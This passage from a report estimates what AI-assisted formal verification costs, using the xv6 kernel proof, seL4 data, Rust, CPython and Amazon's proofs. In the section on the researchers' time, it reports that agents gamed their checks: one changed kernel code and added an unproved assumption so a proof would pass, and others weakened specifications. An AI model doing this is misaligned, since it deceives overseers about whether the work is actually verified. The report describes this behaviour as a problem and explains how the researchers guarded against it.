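| xv6 | 6,657 lines of kernel, plus seven small programs | The console shows only permitted output; the kernel never breaks its own internal rules | $201,000 to $285,000, $30 to $43 a line | Framework, specifications and proof; staff time and machines are estimates | Models of processor, memory and devices; Rocq; a script that reads the kernel's bytes |
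| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 test programs that exercise 123 libraries | No crash or memory error on any input under 64 MB | A few weeks, 180 million lines | Proof only | Models of the processor and of Linux; Rocq |

### What the xv6 theorem covers

The xv6 proof covers more than seL4's in several ways. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, running on RISC-V International's formal description of its processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler, assembler or boot code. In their model, eight cores run at once, interrupts can arrive at any instruction, the disk controller writes directly to memory, and the power can fail at any moment. seL4's proof covers one core and assumes that devices don't interfere with memory.

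The main theorem describes what a user sees. If someone types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a fixed set of errors, such as a failure to start the program when memory runs out. Proving this required verifying the shell and six other small programs as well as the kernel. The theorem also allows for unverified programs, which a user can run in a sandbox where they may print anything but can't change a file unless the user has already opened it for them.

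The theorem has two gaps that matter to a company running AI models. It limits what the system may print without guaranteeing that it prints anything, so a kernel that froze would satisfy it. It also doesn't show that one process can't learn another's data, which the seL4 team did prove about its kernel. A company that wants to keep one customer's data from another would have to pay for that proof separately.

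The work uncovered ten bugs in xv6's kernel and one in `grep`, its text-search program. One kernel bug concerned the instruction cache, where a processor keeps copies of recently used code. The kernel did not clear this cache before starting a new program, so on some processors the program could have run instructions left over from an earlier one. The developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator, which does not reproduce this behaviour.

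### From $3,000 to the full cost

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the xv6 agents read far more tokens than they wrote. An agent works in steps, such as editing a file or running the proof checker. At each step the model receives the whole session again, including earlier messages and the checker's output. Each agent message in the project averaged about 356,000 input tokens and about 480 output tokens.

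Anthropic caches text that the model has already processed and charges much less to read it again. About 98.6% of the project's input came from this cache. The calculation below assumes Anthropic's late-2025 prices for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Tokens | Number | Assumed price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 171.8 billion | $0.50 | $85,900 |
| New input | 2.5 billion | $5 | $12,500 |
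| Output | 235.3 million | $25 | $5,900 |
| Total | | | $104,300 |

At list prices, the AI usage would have cost about 35 times what the researchers paid in subscriptions. The total is approximate because the two researchers used several Claude models with different prices, and their records don't split the tokens by model. If the average price was twice the assumed price, the total would be $209,000, and if it was three fifths of the assumed price, the total would be $63,000. About 9% of the sessions are also missing from the records, because the software deletes old records after 30 days.

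Re-reading cached text makes up 82% of this bill and output only 6%, so an estimate based on the length of the finished proof would miss most of the cost. Long sessions make the work expensive, and halving the average amount of text that an agent carries from step to step would save about 40%. Caching matters even more, because the same tokens would cost about $877,000 without the discount for cached text.

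The researchers did not record their hours. Two people working full time for the project's 102 days would have spent 0.56 person-years, or $168,000 at the assumed labour rate. The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, which suggests a lower figure. If each took five minutes, including reading the agent's last answer, the total would be about 500 hours, or $86,000, close to the cost of two people working half time.

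They also rented several machines but did not report the price. Checking the whole proof takes 81 minutes on a machine with 24 processor cores. If such a machine costs $1.20 an hour, checking everything after each of the project's 7,715 recorded changes would cost about $12,500. This estimate is probably too high, because the proof was much shorter at the start and many changes need only a partial check.

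| Item | With subscriptions | At list prices |
|---|---|---|
| AI usage | $3,000 | $104,000 |
| Machines (estimated) | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Researchers' time, half to full time (estimated) | $84,000 to $168,000 | $84,000 to $168,000 |
| Total | $100,000 to $184,000 | $201,000 to $285,000 |
| Per line of kernel code | $15 to $28 | $30 to $43 |

The full cost is therefore between 33 and 95 times the headline figure, depending on how much time the researchers spent and how they paid for the AI. A company should budget with the right-hand column, because subscriptions have usage limits and a team that runs many agents for months can't count on staying within them.

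Even the higher total is for unusually experienced staff. Kaashoek is one of xv6's authors, and both researchers worked on FSCQ, the 2015 verified file system. They already knew the kernel, the proof method and the mistakes to expect. A team without that background would need more time or have to hire people paid well above the assumed rate.

The $104,000 includes the tools, unlike the lower figures quoted for seL4. The agents wrote 1.27 million lines of Rocq, and other software generated another 330,000. About 21% of the agents' lines describe RISC-V and the rules for reasoning about it, which a proof of another RISC-V kernel could reuse. About 57% concern the xv6 kernel, and most of the rest concern the small programs that run on it. If cost were proportional to line count, the kernel would account for about $60,000. This method probably understates what the framework cost, since the researchers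 had to design it before the agents could do much.

### Where the researchers' time went

The median prompt was 13 words long, and a typical one was an instruction to finish the proof of a named function. The long prompts settled design questions, which the agents handled badly.

For the file system, the agents wrote specifications in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks. Every statement became long and fragile, and the agents eventually could not finish. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made the agents describe files, directories and the links between them instead, and the proofs then succeeded. Agents also needed help with concurrency, where someone has to decide which part of the code may change which shared data, and when. Once a function had a clear specification and those rules were settled, the agents could usually write the proof themselves.

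Several large tasks failed outright. An agent would keep adding definitions and special cases for days without getting closer to the goal. One, asked to show that the kernel stays safe whatever a user's program does, began listing every instruction that such a program might execute. The researchers threw this work away and started again with a more precise request. Three parts of the project took three attempts each. At list prices, an agent used about $48 of tokens per hour, so one that made no progress for two full days would have used about $2,300. The failures did show the researchers what their request had left out.

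Some agents changed the code or the specification when they struggled with a proof. One agent, while trying to verify the function that allocates new files on disk, ran into a bug without recognizing it. It changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption so that the proof would pass. In the project's early months, when specifications and proofs shared files, agents often weakened a specification to make its proof easier. The researchers then put each function's specification in its own file and told the agents which files not to change.

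Near the end, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that all the work was complete. The agent replied that the proof of crash safety was empty. The theorem assumed that the machine began with a fresh disk after every restart, so it did not show that files would survive a power failure. The agents had noted this in a long document that the researchers had not read in full. The proof checker had correctly accepted the theorem, because it was true. Someone has to read the theorem statements, and a budget should include that time.

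Changing a specification was the slowest work, because many finished proofs depended on it. When the researchers began to prove the statement about `echo hello world`, they found that their specifications of the kernel's services were too weak in many places. They discovered the gaps one at a time, and each round took about an hour.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified one program that they knew well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude instead proved a simple property of a large amount of code that other people wrote. The code came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software with fuzzers.

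Each library in OSS-Fuzz has one or more fuzz tests, small programs that pass an input to the library and crash if something goes wrong. These tests implicitly specify that no input should cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how Anthropic turned them into theorems. Each theorem says that the compiled test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks.

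Because the specifications came from existing tests, nobody had to write a new one for each library, but the quality of each guarantee depends on the quality of the test. Suppose a fuzz test for `append`, the faulty function from the start of this reference, cut its input into short texts and added them all to the same buffer. A fuzzer might never fill the buffer exactly, but a proof has to cover every input, so attempting the proof would expose the fault. If the test called `append` only once, on an empty buffer, the proof would succeed and the fault would remain.

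The theorems also cover only a program that runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers use Intel or ARM chips and run a different compiled version of the library. The proof doesn't strictly apply to that version, although it still rules out many mistakes in the source code. Services that handle many requests at once use several threads, so faults in how threads interact remain possible.

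The 180 million lines in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) average about 750,000 per test program. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The kernel part of the xv6 proof has 83 lines per instruction, a smaller difference than one might expect given that the xv6 proof also covers what the kernel does and how eight cores interact.

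OpenNET reports that while searching for proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In the same project, Anthropic used Claude to prove a much stronger property of one component, namely that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. For a company deciding what to buy, the bug fixes may be worth as much as the proofs.

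Anthropic sells the model that did the work, and Zeldovich is among the people it credits, so the project is not independent evidence alongside xv6. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for some programs that Claude could not prove, so the 239 proofs are the successes from a longer list. To budget a similar project, a company would need to know how many programs Claude attempted and how many tokens it spent on the failures, because the company will pay for failed attempts too.

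### How the price varies with the model and the method

Lines of proof are a poor basis for budgeting AI work. The xv6 proof cost about a quarter of a cent a line in subscriptions, or about eight cents at list prices. At those rates, a 600,000-line proof from the Anthropic project would cost either $1,400 or $49,000, even before accounting for differences between the two projects.

The cost per function is easier to use. The xv6 proof covers about 209 kernel functions and took roughly $500 of tokens per function at list prices, or $290 counting only the kernel's share of the lines. Most of these functions are short, about 32 lines on average, and the cost includes all abandoned attempts.

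The choice of model greatly affects the price, as it did for SymCrypt. The MIT researchers used Fable, Anthropic's most capable model, to direct the large tasks and divide them up, and the cheaper Opus and Sonnet to write individual proofs and do routine work, such as making slow proofs faster to check. They found that the cheaper models did this well as long as they didn't have to plan the proof.

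Usage limits can force the same division. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how Claude formalized a recent theorem in financial mathematics. Fable worked until it reached the limit of a personal subscription, and Opus then continued from Fable's notes and plans. Three weeks later Claude had finished a proof of more than 100,000 lines in Isabelle, on a plan that costs about $100 a month. The first seL4 proof, about as long and also in Isabelle, took 8 person-years.

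The comparison favors the AI because Claude was following a finished mathematical argument in a paper, while the seL4 team had to discover its kernel's invariants. Traytel also admits knowing little about financial mathematics, so an expert would still have to check that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper.

How people organize the agents can matter as much as the model. When the MIT researchers moved xv6 to a more realistic model of shared memory, one agent spent about two days revising its design for the disk cache, finding new problems each time. Telling it to step back did not help. The researchers then asked a second agent to study the failed designs and a third to review the new plan. After the plan had gone back and forth about ten times in a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in about two hours. Similar reviews sped up the search for specifications that were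 too weak, because they found several problems at once.

The saving from agents is easiest to picture for small proofs written by hand, though the evidence is weaker. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from the blockchain developer at category.xyz, describes a July 2025 proof that any transaction the company's network accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks, or about $23,000 at the assumed rate. The company guesses that agents could now do more than 95% of the work, leaving about a day for a human. It has not repeated the proof to test that guess, and the proof covers a model of the design rather than the running code.

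### What became cheaper

The two seL4 kernel proofs cost about $20 per line of proof at the assumed labour rate. The xv6 proof, written by AI agents, had a full cost of between 16 and 23 cents per line, roughly a hundredth as much. But the agents wrote 190 lines of proof for each line of kernel code, while the seL4 team wrote 22 for each verified line, so the cost per line of code fell by a factor of only 10 to 15. The xv6 figure includes the cost of tools, and counting seL4's tools as well raises the factor to between 21 and 30.

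Some of that length was deliberate. To save typing, people write general commands that search for the next step. The MIT researchers had agents spell out each step instead, which made the proof longer but quicker to check. An agent later translated the whole development from Rocq to Lean, which halved its length and made it about five times as fast to check.

Researchers' time now makes up 42% to 59% of the total cost at list prices. If AI prices halved again, the cost of a project like xv6 would fall by only 18% to 26%. An estimator who expects cheaper models next year should therefore cut the token budget but keep the staff budget mostly unchanged, unless better models also take over some of the design work, as they took over the loop invariants in SymCrypt.

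Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe the same shift from the perspective of a company that sells verification. They write that as proofs get cheaper, the difficulty moves to the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. Their example is a report by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, that he used a couple of short prompts to have Claude describe one of the company's software packages in Lean and got 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real, but point out that finding them doesn't prove the code correct. A team that only wants to find bugs can use this approach at a small fraction of the cost of a full proof.

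The xv6 figures exclude the work of writing the formal description of RISC-V and the logic for concurrent programs, because both existed before the project began. A company whose servers use another processor would need an equally detailed description of it, and of every accelerator or network card that the proof covers. Those devices are more complex than xv6's disk. The figures do include some upkeep, since the agents repaired the proofs after 26 kernel updates, usually in under an hour each.

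For a new project, a pilot on one component gives a better estimate than any of these averages. The team should record new input, cached input and output tokens separately for each model, log the hours people spend, and keep records of failed attempts.

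## Adjusting the estimate for the size of the system

Every proof of functional correctness with a known cost so far covers fewer than 20,000 lines of code, while the software an AI model runs on has millions. Multiplying a small project's cost per line by a large system's line count gives a good estimate only if the cost per line stays the same as systems grow. The limited evidence suggests that it rises, sometimes steeply, unless engineers can split the system into parts and verify each one separately.

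### A formula for growth

Estimators often describe growth with a power law:

E = a × S^b

In the equation *E* = *a* × *S*^*b*, *E* is the effort or money, *S* is the size in lines, and *a* is a constant that depends on the team, the tools and the property proved. The exponent *b* sets how fast effort grows with size. Doubling the size doubles the effort if *b* is 1, multiplies it by 2.8 if *b* is 1.5 and quadruples it if *b* is 2. Dividing both sides by *S* gives a cost per line of *a* × *S*^(*b*−1), which stays constant only when *b* is 1.

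The table assumes that the first 10,000 lines cost $40 each, near the top of the range for the full cost of xv6.

| Exponent *b* | 10,000 lines | 100,000 lines | 1,000,000 lines | Cost per line at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400,000 | $4 million | $40 million | $40 |
| 1.5 | $400,000 | $13 million | $400 million | $400 |
| 2 | $400,000 | $40 million | $4 billion | $4,000 |

At a million lines, the choice of exponent changes the estimate by a factor of 100, which is larger than the factor AI agents saved on xv6 compared with seL4.

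Average productivity figures don't show this problem. *lf-lean*, a report by Theorem, the formal methods company that worked with Anthropic, gives a median of 2,558 verified lines per person-year across landmark projects. That is about $117 a line at the assumed labour rate. A million lines would cost $117 million at that price, but only if *b* is 1.

In principle, two projects are enough to calculate the exponent, because *b* equals log(E₂/E₁) divided by log(S₂/S₁). The published kernels are unsuitable for this calculation. CertiKOS took 4 person-years for 6,500 lines and Atmosphere took 1.5 person-years for 6,000, which gives an exponent of about 12. The difference in effort comes from the tools and the properties proved, and the two kernels are too close in size to show how effort grows with size. Measurements within a single project are more useful.

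### What the seL4 records show

The seL4 team kept detailed records and analysed them in three studies between 2013 and 2015. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, summarises the results.

The 2013 study compared the size of the specification with the size of the code. For each system call, the researchers counted only the lines of code and specification that the call uses. The sizes of the executable specification and the C code had a nearly linear relationship, with a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The researchers also tried function points, a standard measure of software size that analysts count from a requirements document. The kernel had no such document, so they used its user manual. The correlation with code size was only 0.19, weak enough to be due to chance. A list of features is therefore a poor basis for estimating the size of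 a proof, and an estimator needs the code or a formal specification.

The 2014 study fitted a straight line to length and effort for six parts of the seL4 proof and three specifications, which explained 91% of the variation in person-weeks. A second fit used every line changed in 24 individual contributions and explained 93%. The two fits had clearly different slopes, so a productivity figure based on finished lines can't be applied to changed lines. The first fit also has only nine data points, and the largest proof, at 8 person-years, strongly influences the result.

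The 2015 study compared the number of distinct definitions a statement involves with the total number of lines needed to prove it. In four parts of the seL4 proof and two unrelated Isabelle projects, proof length grew with the square of statement size. For the kernel's abstract invariants, this curve explained 94% of the variation in proof length. The constant in front of the square differed widely between projects, so a new team would have to measure its own.

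This result is seriously limited as a forecasting tool because, in most of the projects, the fit was much weaker until the researchers left out definitions that the proof never used, and nobody knows which those are until the proof exists. Klein and colleagues argue that an experienced engineer could remove the obviously irrelevant ones in advance. They also cite a broader study of about 200 Isabelle developments, in which the square law held well for only about 50. The best fits were mostly software proofs, which is encouraging for forecasting software verification.

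Together, the studies suggest *b* is 2. If specifications grow in proportion to code, proofs grow with the square of specifications, and effort grows in proportion to proofs, then effort grows with the square of code. But the studies measured different things: system calls, whole sub-projects and individual statements. Klein and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that the size of a statement tracks the size of a specification, and leave a predictive model as an open question. All the effort data come from a single kernel, so they don't show what happened when a system became ten times larger.

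The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* applies the square law to Linux, using seL4 as the baseline. The proof of seL4 covered about 10,000 lines and took 8 person-years, by an optimistic estimate. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many, so its proof would take 16 million times the effort, or 128 million person-years.

The essay then estimates how much code a very large project could verify, limiting the effort to 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of what it took to write Linux. If 10,000 lines take 20 person-years, the square law allows about 190,000 lines without AI, 610,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold one. The essay rounds these down to 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million. A tenfold speed-up therefore allows only about three times as much code. It would allow 4.6 times as much if *b* were 1.5, and ten times as much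 if *b* were 1.

The essay gave 3 to 10 times as the most plausible range of speed-ups over the next few years. The xv6 project has already reached the top of that range, at least in cost per line. As the essay states, its model relies on one data point and leaves out the cost of writing specifications.

### Invariants push the exponent up, interfaces pull it down

A plausible cause of the square law is that someone has to show that every function preserves every system-wide invariant. A kernel with 200 functions and 50 such invariants needs 10,000 checks. A kernel ten times larger, with ten times as many of each, needs a million. Most of these checks are trivial because the function never touches the data in question, and tools can handle them. The rest take a lot of work, and they accounted for most of the effort in seL4's first proof.

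A good interface removes most of the checks. The function `append` from the start of this reference requires a length below `cap` and guarantees that the length it returns is also below `cap`. If a program calls it a thousand times, the program's proof can use that contract at every call without re-examining the loop inside. If the function's code changes but the contract doesn't, the proofs about its callers still hold.

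If engineers divide a system of S lines into modules of *m* lines, each of the S/m modules costs a × m^b. The total is a × m^(b−1) × S, which for a given *m* grows in proportion to S however large *b* is. At an exponent of 2, a million lines verified as one piece would cost $4 billion in the table above. A hundred modules of 10,000 lines would cost $40 million, plus the cost of writing the contracts and proving system-wide properties from them. seL4's integrity proof suggests that proving those properties can be fairly cheap.

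Theorem measured the same effect in AI agents. It translated all 1,276 statements in a programming textbook from Rocq to Lean, with a proof that each translation means the same as the original. More than 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and some have as many as 61 dependencies. When a model had to translate a statement together with everything it depends on, the number of successes fell about threefold for each additional dependency, and no attempt with more than nine succeeded. Nine threefold drops reduce the success rate by a factor of about 20,000, so cost grew faster here than a power law with any fixed exponent would predict.

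Theorem then let the models treat already verified dependencies as trusted interfaces. The models finished 97% of the statements without help. The other 39 were held up by six very hard ones, which took people about 15 hours to solve. Theorem estimates that proving the translations by hand would have taken 2.5 person-years. That comparison leaves out the price of the AI usage.

An estimator can therefore find the largest pieces that engineers would have to verify as a unit, apply an exponent of 2 to each and add up the results, rather than choose one exponent for the whole system. For example, a 100,000-line service might have a 20,000-line core, where everything shares the same data, and eight separate modules of 10,000 lines each. At $400,000 for 10,000 lines, the core would cost $1.6 million to verify and the modules $3.2 million. The total is $4.8 million, compared with $4 million if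 *b* = 1 for the whole service and $40 million if *b* = 2.

The estimate is weakest in assuming that the modules are separate. Code written without proof in mind often shares data freely between modules, and separating them may require a redesign, whose cost belongs in the budget too. If two of the 10,000-line modules share data, they have to be verified as one 20,000-line module, and their combined cost doubles from $800,000 to $1.6 million.

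### One function at a time

Two recent projects tackled very large codebases by working through them function by function. They appear below with Theorem's translation.

| Project | Verified code | Property proved | Effort | What the figure covers | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust standard library | 11,970 of 33,955 functions, checked automatically | No out-of-bounds access, bad pointers or certain other memory faults | 16 months, at least 21 outside contributors | Work before and alongside the automatic checks | Checking tool, its solver, Rust compiler |
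| CPython | 4,071 functions, 16% of the code | Theorems about a Lean copy of each function | 613,318 lines | Copies and proofs | Match between copy and C code, Lean, review by an AI agent |
| Theorem's textbook translation | 6,000 lines of Rocq | The Lean version means the same | 15 hours, about $2,600 | Human work on the six hardest statements | Rocq, Lean-to-Rocq importer, specification generator |

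Rust prevents most memory errors automatically, but about 7,500 functions in its standard library are marked "unsafe", which makes the programmer responsible for following some of the safety rules. Another 3,000 or so use unsafe code internally. In November 2024 the Rust Foundation invited anyone to help verify the library. By March 2026 it had published 29 challenges, each with a target, success criteria and a cash reward. Cook and colleagues describe the results in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*.

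In the first 16 months, contributors wrote 725 proof harnesses by hand for a tool called Kani. A harness is like a unit test, but it runs the function on symbolic values that stand for all possible inputs. At about 45 harnesses a month, covering the remaining functions would take around 60 years. Progress on new contracts also levelled off in October 2025.

The project then built a tool that writes harnesses automatically. It produced 16,748, of which 11,970 passed. About 93% of the harnesses for ordinary safe functions passed, but only 806 of the 4,645 for unsafe functions did. An unsafe function often relies on its callers to follow certain rules, and someone has to write those rules down as a contract before a proof can succeed. Counting both manual and automatic work, the project has checked 989 functions against a contract, about 3% of the library.

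For the easy functions, the cost is mostly machine time and grows roughly in proportion to their number. The unsafe functions need people, and recruiting 21 outside contributors did not change that. The property is also narrow, since Kani does not check for data races or for violations of Rust's rules about which pointers may refer to the same memory, or show that functions finish.

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, used AI agents to formalize CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. An agent translates each C function into Lean, tests the translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and proves theorems about it. A second agent must accept the work before it counts. The proofs led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

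The accepted work averages about 150 lines of Lean per function. The xv6 proof has about 3,500 lines of Rocq per kernel function. It would perhaps be half as long in Lean, but that is still more than ten times the average for the accepted work. Much of the difference is probably because the xv6 proof also proves properties of the whole system. At the current average, all of CPython would take about 3.8 million lines. That may be too low, because the agents have covered 35% of the built-in types but only 10% of the interpreter core.

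### The $220,000 estimate for OpenSSL

Shared libraries can lower the cost of verifying a large collection of programs, because one proof can serve every program that uses the library. The collection for Nix, a tool for building and installing software, has more than 140,000 packages, according to *Nixpkgs for the frontend impaired* (Zakaria, 2026). An estimate for this collection, credited to Theorem, puts the cost of verifying OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, at about $220,000 and divides it among the packages that depend on it. With 1,000 such packages, each one's share would be $220.

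VentureBeat describes Theorem as a start-up that offers verification tools to engineering teams, so Theorem has an interest in low estimates. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what work it covers. The xv6 costs show how much verification $220,000 could buy.

| What the xv6 figure includes | Cost per line | Lines for $220,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI subscriptions only | $0.45 | 490,000 |
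| AI usage at list prices | $15.70 | 14,000 |
| List prices, machines and researchers' time | $30 to $43 | 5,100 to 7,300 |

OpenSSL has several hundred thousand lines of code, so $220,000 would pay for verifying it only if subscriptions were the sole expense and the cost per line did not rise with size. If OpenSSL has 500,000 lines, the $3,000 that the MIT researchers paid for subscriptions scales up to $225,000 when *b* is 1, about $2 million when *b* is 1.5, and $17 million when *b* is 2.

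A weaker property would cost less to prove. The no-crash proofs that Anthropic and Theorem produced for 123 libraries suggest that $220,000 could be realistic for a similar guarantee about OpenSSL. However, other packages could not easily rely on that guarantee, because it covers only one test program. They would need a contract for each OpenSSL function they call, specifying its results and the memory it changes. Dividing the cost among dependants therefore assumes a stronger and more expensive proof. Each package's own code would still need verifying.

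An estimate for so much software also depends on how fast AI improves. Theorem's published evidence for the rate of improvement is a chart of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time they take a person. The chart adapts one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which task length grows exponentially. Theorem fitted only the height of the curve to three earlier verification benchmarks and took the growth rate from METR's data on ordinary programming. It then added its own translation project as a fourth point and fitted a new curve.

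Four points are too few to establish a doubling time, and the newest one strongly affects the estimate. Theorem placed the points by timing people on the hardest problem that AI had solved in each benchmark, and it counted only the time to write the program, not the proof. A doubling in task length also need not halve the price, because an agent that can work on longer tasks may use more tokens on each one.

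At list prices, AI usage for 500,000 lines would cost about $7.8 million at xv6's rate, even if *b* were 1. Prices would have to halve about five times to bring that down to $220,000, which would take less than two years if they halve every four months and about five years if they halve annually. A team that plans to start sooner should budget at current prices.

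## Adjusting the estimate for how often the code changes

The estimates so far cover proving a single version of a program. Most software keeps changing, and a change can invalidate finished proofs. Repairing those proofs, called proof maintenance, has taken anywhere from two minutes of an agent's time to two person-years. The number of edited lines poorly predicts how much repair a change will need.

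### Why a small change can break many proofs

A change of a few lines can break many proofs because system-wide invariants tie functions together. Heiser et al. report that the seL4 team proved about 80 such invariants. Changing an invariant means reconsidering all the code that relies on it or could break it.

The function `append` from the start of this reference can illustrate four kinds of change. Suppose fifty functions in a program write to the same buffer, and all rely on `used` being less than `cap`.

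| Kind of change | Example | What needs a new proof |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation | An edit elsewhere makes the compiler put `append` at a different address | Nothing, if the proof is about the C code; every step that mentions the address, if it is about the compiled program |
| Local edit | A faster library routine replaces the copying loop | Only `append`, because its contract stays the same |
| New feature | A new function removes the last text by searching back for a comma | The new function, and all fifty old ones, which must now never add a text that contains a comma |
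| Changed invariant | `append` stops writing the zero byte, to save space | Every function that relies on `used` being less than `cap` |

The last change edits only two lines, but it makes `used` equal to `cap` when the buffer is full. A function that writes one byte at `buf[used]` without checking was safe before and now writes past the end of a full buffer. Some of the proofs break because the code is now wrong, so repairing them requires fixing the code.

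### What changes cost the seL4 team

The main seL4 proof is about C source code, so relocation does not affect it. The developers published rough figures for the other kinds of change. These figures all date from before AI agents could help.

| Change | Size of the change | Effort to prove the kernel again | At the assumed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizations that keep the same behaviour | Small | Low, roughly in proportion to the size of the edit | Not published |
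| A system call that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Under 1 person-week | Under $6,000 |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Changed 12% of the Haskell prototype and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years | $450,000 to $600,000 |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year | $300,000 |
| A specification with no open choices | Mainly the abstract specification | 18.5 person-months | $460,000 |

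The change in the third row took a lot of proof effort because the new code needed many new invariants, which the whole kernel had to preserve. The old invariants needed only minor adjustments. Reply capabilities, a smaller addition, made calls between programs faster. A capability is a token that gives a program the right to use something, and reply capabilities violated earlier assumptions about how the kernel used these tokens. Relative to the amount of code involved, they took at least five times as much proof effort as the interrupts and page tables.

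The last row comes from Klein and colleagues. The abstract specification left open some choices, such as the scheduler's, so it would have allowed code that bases those choices on another program's secret. The team had to remove the open choices before it could prove confidentiality. Doing that and repairing the correctness proof took nearly as much work as the confidentiality proofs, which took 20.4 person-months. Proving a stronger theorem can therefore also require reworking existing proofs.

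The people who made these changes had written the original proofs, so a team that inherited the kernel would probably have needed longer. But Heiser and his co-authors point out that verification eliminates one common kind of change, fixes for implementation bugs.

Nobody seems to have published how much work it takes to move the seL4 proofs to a new processor. Heiser reported in 2026 that the proofs had grown from 200,000 lines to well over a million. At the original team's rate of 14,000 to 18,000 lines per person-year, another 800,000 lines would take 44 to 57 person-years, or $13 million to $17 million. This estimate is probably too high, because a port can adapt much of an existing proof, but it suggests that later proofs have cost more than the first ones.

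A proof can lag years behind the code. The team had proved confidentiality for an older Arm processor by 2014, but in March 2026 the same proof for 64-bit Arm was still unfinished. Researchers described seL4's controls on how much processor time each program may use in 2018, and Heiser expected verification of those controls to finish in 2027. Customers who need a new feature early have to run it unverified. Suppliers can also make evidence obsolete. The team's analysis of worst-case running times became outdated when Arm stopped publishing how long each instruction takes, and the team has since redone it for a RISC-V processor.

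### Proof on every change at Amazon

Amazon's s2n is a library for TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. Since November 2016, proofs about three parts of it have run automatically on every proposed change, alongside the ordinary tests. The three parts are a random-number generator, the TLS handshake and HMAC, which detects altered messages.

The proofs use SAW, a tool that translates a C function and its specification into formulas and has solvers check that the two agree. The solvers start from scratch each time, so a developer can often rewrite the inside of a function without changing the proof. People mainly have to repair the proof when a function's arguments or stored data change, but a new field that doesn't affect the verified calculation, such as one for logging, needs no repair.

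In roughly their first year, the proofs ran 956 times and people had to update them three times, each time before code review ended. The repair rate per relevant change is higher than three in 956, because many of those runs followed edits to other code.

The work took three months each for HMAC and the random-number generator and eight for the handshake, or $350,000 in total at the assumed rate. The HMAC proofs are incomplete. They cover six hash functions, three key sizes and six message sizes, and take about ten minutes to run. Covering every message size up to TLS's limit of 16 kilobytes would have taken too long to run on every change, so the team chose sizes that exercise every branch of the code.

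Dodds, Launchbury and Magill say in *Formal Methods at Scale* that these proofs need careful initial design but can often be rerun automatically afterwards, which they consider necessary for production use. According to *Verification is Engineering*, a later talk about the Amazon proofs, the verified code grew from about 200 lines to nearly 3,000, and the cost of code changes and proof maintenance rose greatly. The handshake proof was affected most because developers kept changing that code. The three repairs in the first year are therefore a poor forecast for a larger or more frequently changed codebase, and the talk gives no figure for the increase.

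Amazon has also tried proving memory safety, a property that costs less to verify. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes such proofs for AWS C Common, a library of basic data structures. The tool, CBMC, unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, checks that this is enough, and then uses a solver to look for an input that causes an error. One engineer and two interns covered 171 functions in 24 weeks. If all three worked full time at the assumed rate, the work cost about $415,000, or $2,400 a function.

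The median proof takes 88 seconds. Starting the automatic checks takes another 359 seconds on average, so a developer typically waits about seven and a half minutes, mostly for machines to start. The proofs run in parallel, so adding functions hardly lengthens the wait.

The team kept the proofs in the same repository as the code, and made developers who renamed a file or changed an interface responsible for fixing the proofs too. When a proof failed, the developer saw a concrete sequence of steps leading to the error, much as with a failed test. The specifications also ran as checks during ordinary testing, which could expose wrong assumptions about how callers behave. Developers later added 89 specifications of their own.

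Chong and colleagues don't report how often proofs needed repair. They call long-term maintenance an open challenge and ask how the proofs will stay up to date after the verification team moves to another project. A budget should name the people who will maintain the proofs, because developers without that responsibility may disable a failing proof.

### How agents updated the xv6 proof

The xv6 project has the best measurements of what maintenance costs when agents do it. Its proof is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, and almost any edit to the C code changes those bytes by moving functions to new addresses and altering the instructions that call them. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* concedes that human engineers would be unlikely to repair every proof after each recompilation.

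The researchers moved the proof to a new version of the kernel 26 times. They could measure 25 of these updates, from the prompt that requested the update to the finished commit.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median update | 35 minutes of agent time, 2 prompts |
| Cheapest update | 2 minutes |
| Most expensive update | 12.2 hours |
| All 25 updates | 39.5 hours, 157 prompts |
| Share of the project's agent time | 1.8% |

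Across all 26 updates, tools regenerated about 1.5 million lines, and agents changed 118,000 lines of specification and proof. Most of those changes were mechanical. The agents also wrote tools to reduce the work needed for later updates, such as scripts that correct address offsets throughout the proofs and a scheme that refers to functions by name instead of address.

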